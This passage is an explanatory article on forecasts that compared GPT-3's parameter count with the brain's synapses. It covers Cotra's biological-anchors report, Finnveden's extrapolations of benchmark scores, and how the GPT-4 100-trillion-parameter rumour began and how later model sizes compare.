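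The post's writer accepted that GPT-3 should be compared with the brain's language areas but doubted that the two work alike. If the visual cortex really were a network with weight sharing, and scientists had only invented networks without it, they would probably find similar patterns in similar layers of both and wrongly conclude that the visual cortex had no weight sharing. Matching activity shows that a model and a brain represent similar information, but it is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way or that a parameter does the same work as a synapse.

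The blogger noted that the language models of 2022 were much worse than people at abstract logic and long-term consistency, and thought these abilities probably depend on other parts of the brain, on contact with the physical world, or on both. Later language models became strong at mathematics and programming. If people rely on other brain regions for those skills, then language models' abilities extend beyond those of the language areas, and 6% of the brain's synapses is too small a number to compare their parameters with.

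## How did the comparison relate to forecasts based on the brain's computation?

Comparing parameters with synapses only works if someone can say what each of them does. In 2020 two researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy started instead from how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Ajeya Cotra used a figure of that kind to work out how much compute it might take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford it. Forecasters call such a starting point a brain anchor. The synapse count is one of several inputs to these calculations, and the model's parameter count is a result.

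### How fast is the brain?

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate the brain's speed. The most direct one multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. If computing the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's speed is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought this range covered learning as well as ordinary signalling, and that other kinds of signalling in the brain would not add much.

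Multiplying 100 trillion synapses by one spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is in the middle of the range. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that this speed was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. The synapse count accounts for a factor of 10, the spike rate for another 10, and the FLOP per spike for 100. Even a perfect count of the brain's synapses would leave a thousandfold range. The largest source of uncertainty is what happens when a spike arrives, which is also what the disputes about elaborate neurons concern.

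### From speed to size

Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She defined a transformative model as one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain's computation.

Cotra then raised the estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, for a model that people would build. Some adjustment was necessary because AI methods improve over time, and a calculation based only on the brain would have given the same requirement in 1980 as in 2020. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared machines with their natural counterparts and found that the machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. But a transformative model would not need every ability that evolution gave animals, and Cotra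 guessed that this reduced the requirement about tenfold. The final tenfold increase was a judgement, and she put a wide range around it.

The next step is to estimate a network's number of parameters by dividing its FLOP/s by the FLOP it spends on each parameter per second. A model like GPT-3 uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and people read about four words a second. If a token is roughly a word, the model would use 8 FLOP per parameter per second at that reading speed, or about 10. A model of this type running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 10¹⁵ parameters.

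To allow for other designs, Cotra assumed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time the network runs, and 0.1 to 10 runs per second, which roughly covers the speeds at which synapses fire and people talk, read, type and react. Together these give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, with 10 in the middle. She expected developers to aim above the middle, since a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, so she divided by about 30 instead of 10. This gave 300 trillion (3 × 10¹⁴) parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

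Cotra remarked that this is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, which she put at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The agreement looks like support for equating a parameter with a synapse, but much of it comes from the method. Using 100 trillion synapses and the central values for everything else, the whole chain is

10¹⁴ synapses × 10 FLOP per synapse per second × 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

The calculation multiplies the synapse count by one number and then divides the result by another of similar size. Other plausible divisors give estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters for the same brain.

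Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* puts the 80% interval of Cotra's model at 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters. GPT-3, at 1.75 × 10¹¹, is just below that interval, and the top is 10,000 times the popular synapse count of 100 trillion. If the interval leaves equal chances on either side, Cotra's model gave roughly a 10% chance that a network less than twice the size of GPT-3 would be large enough, whereas a forecast that treats 100 trillion as the target rules this out.

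### From size to training compute

Cotra's formula for training compute has three factors:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, where a subjective second is the amount of data a person would take in during one second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one training sample. KP^α is the number of samples needed, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Theory suggested an α of 1, and fits to experiments ranged from 0.37 to 1.39. Cotra settled on about 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many samples.

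The horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better. For GPT-3 it is one token, or about a quarter of a second, because the next token shows whether the prediction was right. For a model that plays a strategy game it may be minutes. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anything from one second to several years.

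She argued for a long horizon because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. By her count, GPT-3 had read for the equivalent of 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. She doubted that researchers could write a learning rule as efficient as human learning, so she thought training would have to discover one. Efficient learning evolved over generations that lasted months or years, and judging whether one model learns better than another might take about as long as one of those generations.

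She also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A person can judge right away whether an action is likely to help later, as adults do when they make children brush their teeth. Long arguments are made of short steps, so a model could learn the steps and combine them. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones.

A toy calculation in the report shows how much depends on the last of these. Suppose a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

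Cotra divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, and added three hypotheses that use different anchors. Her probabilities for which approach would have worked with the least computation in 2020 were as follows.

| Hypothesis | What sets the training compute | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computing up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
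| Short horizon | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the above | – | 10% |

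The genome hypothesis uses the 750 megabytes of information in human DNA as the parameter count, because evolution searched for good genomes, not good sets of synapses. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network so compact. To estimate the total computation of evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds, the time since the first neurons, by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, her estimate for all the animals alive at any one time. Most of that comes from tiny worms called nematodes. She assumed there were 10²¹ of them, each computing at about 10,000 FLOP/s.

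The medium-horizon hypothesis has 35% of the probability on each side, so the overall median is near that hypothesis's median, between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ FLOP. That is about 100 billion times GPT-3's training compute.

The argument people drew from GPT-3 corresponds to one row of the table. One reader of the draft objected that language models had recently grown a hundredfold a year, which would bring them to 100 trillion parameters in two years. Cotra replied that anyone who expected a brain-sized GPT to be transformative should put most of their probability on the short-horizon hypothesis. She found that view plausible, but the evidence from GPT-3 had not persuaded her that short horizons would be enough.

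Even that row requires far more than adding parameters to GPT-3. The Chinchilla rule, published two years later, gives almost the same compute. Under that rule, a model with 300 trillion parameters would be trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take 6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra thought optimistic for 2020, the training would have cost about $100 trillion. Lex Fridman had calculated $2.6 billion for training a model with 100 trillion parameters on the same amount of text as GPT-3.

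### Three distances between GPT-3 and the brain

GPT-3 was hundreds of times short of the brain by two measures and only about three times short by another.

| What is compared | GPT-3 | Brain | GPT-3 as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and synapses | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 1/571 |
| Speed, at four tokens a second | 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1/714 |
| Training and a lifetime's computing | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1/3 |

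The size and speed ratios nearly match because, on these figures, the brain performs 10 FLOP per synapse per second and GPT-3 performs 8 per parameter. If Carlsmith's range is right, the speed ratio could be anywhere from 1/70,000 to 1/7.

The lifetime ratio is much closer because GPT-3 was trained on about 75 lifetimes' worth of reading. Its 300 billion tokens would take 75 billion seconds to read at four tokens a second, and Cotra counted a human lifetime up to peak productivity, at about age 32, as one billion seconds. Training also takes about three times as many FLOP per token as reading does. Multiplied together, these factors come to 225, which reduces a 714-fold gap to a threefold one.

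All three can be true of the same model, because a small network that reads for 75 lifetimes can use nearly as much compute as a large brain that learns for one. But the ratios suggest different ways to close the gap. If GPT-3's problem was its size, the network had to be several hundred times larger. The compute for transformative AI was almost within reach in 2020, however, if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. Daniel Kokotajlo thought a network with 100 trillion parameters that read for only one lifetime might already be transformative. Training it would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 4 × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under eight times GPT-3's training compute and would cost about $35 million at the price per FLOP that Li estimated for GPT-3.

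No known training method would teach so large a network much from so little text. For her neural-network hypotheses, which she gave a combined 65% probability, Cotra used the brain's speed to set the model's speed and size, then estimated the amount of training from experiments with existing networks. Only in the lifetime hypothesis was the amount of training based on a person's learning.

### Why the lifetime hypothesis got 5%

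Cotra set the median requirement at about 1,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, for three reasons. AI systems had already trained on far more experience than people get and still fell well short of transformative. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Machines also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, a larger ratio than for running them. Finally, babies may be born with some knowledge, for example of faces and solid objects, that a network would have to learn.

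Even after this adjustment, the hypothesis implied a good chance that a few hundred million dollars would have paid for transformative AI in 2020. Cotra saw this as strong evidence against the hypothesis, since several companies could have spent that much and none had built it. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar used, and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

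Kokotajlo objected that the same evidence should also count against the hypotheses that require a great deal of computation. He argued that the deep learning boom was smaller than one would expect if transformative AI needed only ten times more computation, but much bigger than one would expect if it needed fifteen orders of magnitude more. He thought both adjustments should be small, because they rest on guesses about what the market should look like in the years before transformative AI.

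Another reader disagreed with how Cotra had matched biology to machine learning. The reader compared training a network to one person's learning, the parameters to the synapses that learning changes, and the code specifying the network's design and learning rule to the genome. On this view, researchers would need one lifetime's compute for each attempt and perhaps 10 to 100 attempts to get the design right. The total of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is at least a hundred thousand times less than Cotra's short-horizon median. The reader also thought no version of the exercise was likely to reveal much, because brains and present networks run different kinds of algorithm.

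Cotra described two ways in which the lifetime hypothesis could still come true. Researchers might find a method that learns from far less data, or a model running at only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, with about as many parameters, might be enough. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are within that range. She thought the second unlikely because it would mean that people had designed networks much more efficient than brains. If it happened, the synapse count would have been a poor guide to the size AI needed.

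### From compute to dates

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, until it levelled off at about 1% of the largest economy's output. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the 50% date to 2050 and thought a reasonable person could put it anywhere between 2040 and 2080.

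On her assumptions, the 10³¹ FLOP required under the short-horizon hypothesis would become affordable in about 2035. That puts the brain-sized model about 15 years after GPT-3, much later than the two years suggested by recent growth in model size.

The synapse count matters more to this forecast than to the simple one. If the brain's estimated speed is ten times higher, each second of the model's experience takes ten times as much compute. The model is also ten times as large, so it needs about six times as many samples. Training compute therefore rises about 60-fold. Once spending levels off, around 2040, each further tenfold increase in training compute takes about four years, so a tenfold error in the synapse count would move the date by about seven years.

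Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought every discussion of the subject should start from it. But he put the probable compute requirement substantially lower than Cotra did. He thought 10³⁵ FLOP was far more than AI would probably need, and so too high to be the midpoint. A median 300 times lower would bring her date forward by about a decade, to the early 2040s, even if her estimate of the brain's speed stayed the same. They disagreed largely about how to weigh the rows of the table, and no measurement of the brain could have settled that.

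### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky says that people keep making estimates inspired by biology, that these have never worked, and that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another one that puts AI 30 years away. According to Alexander, he also dismisses the defence that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too.

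According to Alexander's later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected a new idea to make the calculation irrelevant, much as people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. He also thought this pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's, because if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then.

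His objection also applies to the parameter comparison, which assumes that a machine's needs resemble a brain's. But such estimates have a better record than the paraphrase suggests, since Gwern judged in 2020 that Moravec's forecasts were holding up. Kokotajlo's argument about birds and planes gives a reason why the brain might work as a rough guide to scale even if nobody copies it.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds. He replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made about how transformative AI would come about, but he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him. He valued the method for setting limits on the date rather than finding the exact year, as the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates.

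Cotra gave a 90% chance that, with 2020's methods, transformative AI would take no more compute than evolution used. Someone can accept that without believing that a network needs 300 trillion parameters or that a parameter resembles a synapse. They need only assume that researchers can do at least as well as evolution, a blind search that ran for hundreds of millions of years. If the world can afford that much compute this century, transformative AI this century is likely.

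This defence supports the method's upper limit much better than its lower one. An approach that needed less computation than any on the list would bring AI earlier, and Cotra lowered the odds of such approaches because nobody had yet made one work. In 2026 Alexander noted that her model had given less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters by then thought most likely.

### How the forecast held up

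In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this change moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then used figures from Epoch AI to compare the inputs with what had happened between 2020 and 2025, and found that the biggest mistake was in the growth rates.

According to Alexander's 2026 review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the forecast rate gives growth by a factor of about 600, and the actual rate gives about 140,000.

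The forecasts were close on spending and on the price of computing. They left out the trend towards longer training runs and badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, assuming 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put the rate at about 2.7-fold a year.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which Fridman also used to estimate how prices would fall. She assumed slower algorithmic progress than the study found because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative task than on a simple benchmark. Later research suggested that methods instead improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast.

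With the corrected growth rates, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives 2030. As a rough check, if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it would pass Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP late in 2030.

Alexander concluded that the choice of anchor mattered little. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the low and high anchors cancel out. He thought Yudkowsky had been wrong, at least so far, about the need for a new idea. He saw the language models of 2024, which reason at length before answering, as a noticeable bend in the trend but not a new paradigm. Yudkowsky was right, though, that 2050 was too late.

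Alexander praises the anchors more than his evidence supports. Crox corrected the estimate of how fast compute grows but kept Cotra's estimate of how much AI requires, so his date of 2030 assumes that requirement and does not test it. Even if the growth rate is exactly right, the requirement could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction, and Cotra's table allows for errors of that size.

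The short-horizon hypothesis will be tested sooner. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it will reach 10³¹ FLOP in 2027. Developers will then be able to match the performance Cotra expected from a model with 300 trillion parameters trained with 2020 methods. They will need fewer parameters to do it, because much of the growth in effective compute comes from getting the same performance with less computing. Unlike the brain's synapse count, the number of parameters needed for a given ability keeps falling.

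## Did GPT-3's test scores point to human-level results at brain size?

Cotra used the brain's speed to work out how large a capable network would have to be. Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate this from test results. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, posted in December 2020, he extended GPT-3's scores to larger models and looked for the size at which they would get nearly everything right. An answer near 100 trillion parameters would support the claim that networks become capable at brain size, which otherwise rested on little more than an analogy.

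### From test scores to compute

Brown and colleagues had run eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of language tests. Each prompt included a few worked examples, and the models got no other training for the task, a method researchers call few-shot testing. In one question, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school, and the model has to identify "he" as Robert. Finnveden grouped the tests into eleven categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic.

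Guessing earns more points on some tests than on others, so Finnveden put every score on a scale from chance to the best possible result. HellaSwag, for example, asks for the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. Guessing gets 25% right and, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), people get about 95%. Finnveden usually set the maximum about 5% above people's score, which is roughly 100% here. GPT-3 got 79.3%, which becomes (79.3 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 72%.

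OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, so he did not simply plot these scores against model size. That was far more text than the small models could use efficiently and barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore did unusually well for their size, and a trend drawn through their scores would understate how much a larger model gains when it is trained on enough text.

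Finnveden plotted the scores against the loss instead, and used the 2020 scaling law to estimate the parameters, training text and compute each loss would require. This assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is large and trained on little. He thought small deviations from this on individual tests would probably average out.

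He extended the trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves that flatten near the maximum. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%. The S-curves seemed a better middle guess, though they might be pessimistic because the scores so far showed little sign of flattening.

Scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and a test called ANLI did not follow straight lines. Arithmetic and unscrambling scores stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose sharply. Finnveden thought these tasks were narrow enough that a model improves quickly once it learns how to do them. Gwern blamed the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens, which hides individual digits and letters, and noted that adding commas to numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition. ANLI was hard because its makers had people write questions that fooled a language model, trained a new model on those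 questions, and repeated the process over three rounds. Only the largest GPT-3 had begun to make progress on it.

### Where the curves reached the top

Finnveden concluded that near-best scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, costing about $1 billion. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach them with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software might cut that to $10 billion to $100 billion, even allowing for a shortage of text, and cheaper hardware might cut it tenfold again within five to ten years.

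On the same graph, he drew a line at 200 trillion parameters to represent the brain's synapses, which he called "approximately analogous" to parameters. Another line marked Cotra's median estimate for a transformative model. He put all of these on one scale using a rule that compute grows as the 1.74th power of model size.

| Point on the graph | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
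| GPT-3 | 1 | 175 billion |
| Near-best scores, at the earliest | 1,000 | 9 trillion |
| Near-best scores, likely range | 100,000 to 1 million | 130 to 490 trillion |
| Brain's synapses, as Finnveden counted them | 200,000 | 200 trillion |
| Cotra's median | 400,000 | 300 trillion |

Both the synapse count and Cotra's median fall inside the range in which Finnveden expected near-best scores. But his best guess was that a model scaled up that far would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks. None of the tests pushes people to the limit of their ability, and he saw little in them that bears on making long plans, understanding a particular person deeply or producing new scientific ideas. He thought the model could probably automate much of the work of customer service, personal assistants and research assistants, but not most of the economy.

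Finnveden connected the scores to human-level AI through an assumption in Cotra's model that a network needs about as many parameters for tasks that take days as for predicting one token, and that only the amount of training differs. If that is right, a network large enough to match people on short language tests is also large enough for everything else. He adopted the assumption without much confidence, and was unsure whether task length was even a coherent variable for a forecast.

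### Gwern's estimate and the human level

Gwern's estimate that human-level text prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute rests on his guess that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. He found no human results for the web text in question, so he relied on two other datasets. On one, GPT-2 had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing among) of 43, against an estimated 12 for people. On the other, LAMBADA, the reader guesses the last word of a passage. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 1.92 on it after seeing examples, and OpenAI put people at 1 to 2 without giving a source.

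Finnveden objected that Gwern had used the rate at which GPT-3's loss on ordinary text fell with scale, although its loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster. He added that Gwern's formula probably fails for very large models and that the human figure had no source. If progress continued at the pace seen so far, he thought about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, might be enough to match paid online workers on the tests most like next-word prediction. At the slower pace of ordinary text, he estimated that LAMBADA would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 3 million times GPT-3's compute. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the assumed pace. The choice of formula matters little, since Finnveden's own scaling law gives about 10³⁰ FLOP for Gwern's human-level loss of 0.86.

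The estimated human perplexity of 12 turned out to be wrong. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure to a study that had people rate how human some sentences seemed, without asking them to predict anything. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings given to weak language models and extended it far beyond the data.

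Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, for a total of 18,530 guesses. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56%, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. People who practised for about five hours did no better. Unfamiliar token boundaries may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, which estimated the probabilities people give to different tokens, they also did worse than models of about GPT-2's size.

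GPT-3 therefore predicted ordinary text better than people in 2020, though it was much worse at many other things. A model can beat people's average prediction on web text by knowing how often rare names and phrases occur, so that target is too easy to support Gwern's argument about understanding. Finnveden's trends suggest that a lower loss may still bring more ability, but matching people's loss does not show that a model has matched their other abilities.

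### How much the agreement was worth

Daniel Kokotajlo took Finnveden's result as support for a general impression that GPT-like models would reach human-level performance at about brain size. Finnveden had made a weaker claim, that his curves were consistent with Cotra's median and were some evidence for it.

Cotra had derived her median from a synapse count, so it would have been close to the brain's line on his graph whatever GPT-3's scores had been. Only Finnveden's curves added new information, and they were imprecise. He considered three to six orders of magnitude more compute plausible, which corresponds to 9 to 490 trillion parameters. Cotra's interval was so wide that the curves could have pointed to a model only twice the size of GPT-3 and still agreed with it.

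The position of the curves also depended on which tests people were using in 2020. HellaSwag's makers wanted questions that were trivial for people but on which the best models at the time scored under 50%. WinoGrande's makers, who wrote the question about Robert and Samuel, used an algorithm to filter easy shortcuts out of 44,000 problems, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). Researchers replace such tests once models solve them. A similar exercise would probably have found that near-best scores needed a smaller network in 2017, when the tests were easier, and a larger one in 2023, when they were harder, even though the brain's synapse count was the same.

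A language researcher who debated the post with Finnveden also questioned the human scores. When people disagree about an ambiguous question, the test marks some of their answers wrong, which lowers the score a model has to match. The researcher pointed out that programs already made fewer errors on a standard test of sentence grammar than the people who had labelled it, yet nobody would have said that computers understood grammar. Finnveden replied that requiring a machine to have no weaknesses is too strict a standard. Chess programs beat the best players in the 1990s, but for long afterwards a person and a program together could beat a program alone. That standard would put the date when computers surpassed people at chess at least 20 years too late.

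The Chinchilla result then made the two estimates diverge. Finnveden explained why in the discussion under his first follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). Developers could now reach a given loss with less compute, so test scores should approach the top sooner. But a model of a given size needed much more text than Cotra had assumed, so a brain-sized network would take more compute to train. When Finnveden put the new text requirement into his copy of Cotra's model, the median compute for her network-based estimates rose about 300-fold.

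One commenter estimated from the published charts that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷, which would put the two methods more than four orders of magnitude apart. Finnveden thought this estimate was too crude, partly because DeepMind and OpenAI had measured loss on different text. Still, a discovery about training had moved the test-score forecast earlier and the brain-size forecast later, which would be odd if both estimated the same threshold.

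### The forecast against later models

Google's PaLM was the first outside check on Finnveden's curves, in April 2022. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's compute. Google's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports that the model beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks.

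PaLM's average score was right on the trend Finnveden had fitted to GPT-3. Its scores for common sense and reading comprehension matched their curves, its scores on the SuperGLUE tests were above theirs, and its scores for sentence completion, pronoun questions and factual questions were below. Finnveden gave the average little weight because his way of combining the categories was arbitrary. He was also slightly disappointed by the result, because he thought two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend. The eightfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM is a small part of the 100,000-fold or greater increase his forecast covered.

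In May 2023 he redrew the graph with newer scaling laws and added GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size and had published its results on only a few of the tests. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the same as people, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, up from GPT-3's 77.7% but still below people's 94%.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's. If better algorithms added another factor of 2.7 a year for two and a half years, GPT-4's effective compute was about 800 times GPT-3's. That is close to the thousandfold increase at which Finnveden thought near-best scores could first appear. His compute forecast was therefore fairly accurate for sentence completion, one of GPT-3's strongest categories. But his rule implies that a model with that much compute would have about 8 trillion parameters, and GPT-4 is rumoured to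 have 1.8 trillion.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, on the newer tests MMLU and BIG-Bench. Overall scores rose fairly smoothly with scale, consistent with an S-curve. This makes compute a promising basis for forecasting test scores, but it gives no reason to expect scores to reach their maximum when a model has as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

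*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion parameters, scores 83% on HellaSwag without special training. That is higher than GPT-3's score, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Mistral 7B scored 96% after training on HellaSwag's practice questions with both right and wrong answers. But Finnveden had said in 2020 that he would not be very impressed by a specially trained model matching people on a single test, since it can pick up patterns specific to that test. The 83% is therefore the better comparison with GPT-3, and it shows that the size needed for a given score was falling quickly.

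Scores near the top also became harder to interpret. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* found HellaSwag questions with grammatical errors, questions with no good answer, and wrong options so implausible that the right one is obvious. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that researchers checked a range of older tests by hand and corrected or removed the faulty questions. On most of the original tests, wrong labels or bad questions caused most of the models' apparent errors. But almost every leading model made genuine mistakes on almost every corrected test, including simple ones.

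## How large did language models become after GPT-3, and what could they do?

Finnveden tracked progress by compute, but most people who compared GPT-3 with the brain used the parameter count. According to a rumour that began in 2021, GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, as many as the popular figure for the brain's synapses. By late 2026 the largest language model with a published size had 2.8 trillion parameters, but the companies with the strongest models kept those models' sizes secret. Mathematicians were by then using AI to prove famous conjectures.

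### The rumour about GPT-4

The rumour's first public source was Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021 Cerebras presented a cluster of its chips, each cut from an entire silicon wafer. In *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, an article for Wired, Knight (2021) reported that the cluster could run a network with 120 trillion connections, about a hundred times as many as the largest networks of the day. Feldman told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years.

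Feldman had a commercial interest in very large models. Cerebras was advertising its system as the first to work at the scale of the brain, and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the system's capacity with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. A company planning a network of that size would have needed such a machine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Cerebras but did not repeat the figure. Asked whether a GPT a hundred times larger would be smarter, he told Wired it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic".

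A month later a newsletter writer turned Feldman's remark into the headline "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". The writer apologized before GPT-4 came out, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, and described how the claim became more definite. The headline dropped Feldman's "about", and the article changed "several years" to "a few years". The article drew 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches.

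Altman denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meetup. The Decoder reported that about 250 people attended, mostly from the forum LessWrong. Altman had asked them not to share what he said. Some did anyway, but the newsletter writer didn't publish a correction until April 2022. The rumour spread furthest after ChatGPT brought millions of new people to the subject in late 2022. They shared pictures of a small circle marked GPT-3 beside an enormous one marked GPT-4, and two such posts on Twitter reached 5 million views. In January 2023 Altman called the figures "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the picture.

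The circles originated before Feldman's remark. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Sam Altman*, recorded six days after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Fridman told Altman that the picture came from a talk Fridman gave on GPT-3 in 2020. He now thought he should have called the imaginary model in it "GPT-N" instead of GPT-4HB. If he was right about the picture, its number was the popular synapse count attached to the name of a future product, not a leak from OpenAI.

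Altman compared the interest in parameter counts to the gigahertz race among processor makers in the 1990s and 2000s. He said few people know how many gigahertz their phone has, and that they care about what it can do. At an MIT event the next month, he predicted the end of the era of giant models. Fortune (2023) linked this to the models' cost, since GPT-4 had reportedly taken $100 million to train. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count, as BigDATAwire (2023) noted. If outside estimates of 1 to 1.8 trillion are right, the rumoured 100 trillion was 55 to 100 times too high.

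### The published record

Altman was right about dense models, such as GPT-3, in which every token passes through every parameter. In mid-2022, shortly after the Chinchilla result, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense language model. No developer has since published a larger one. He also dismissed the parameter counts of mixture-of-experts models as a way to impress people who do not understand them.

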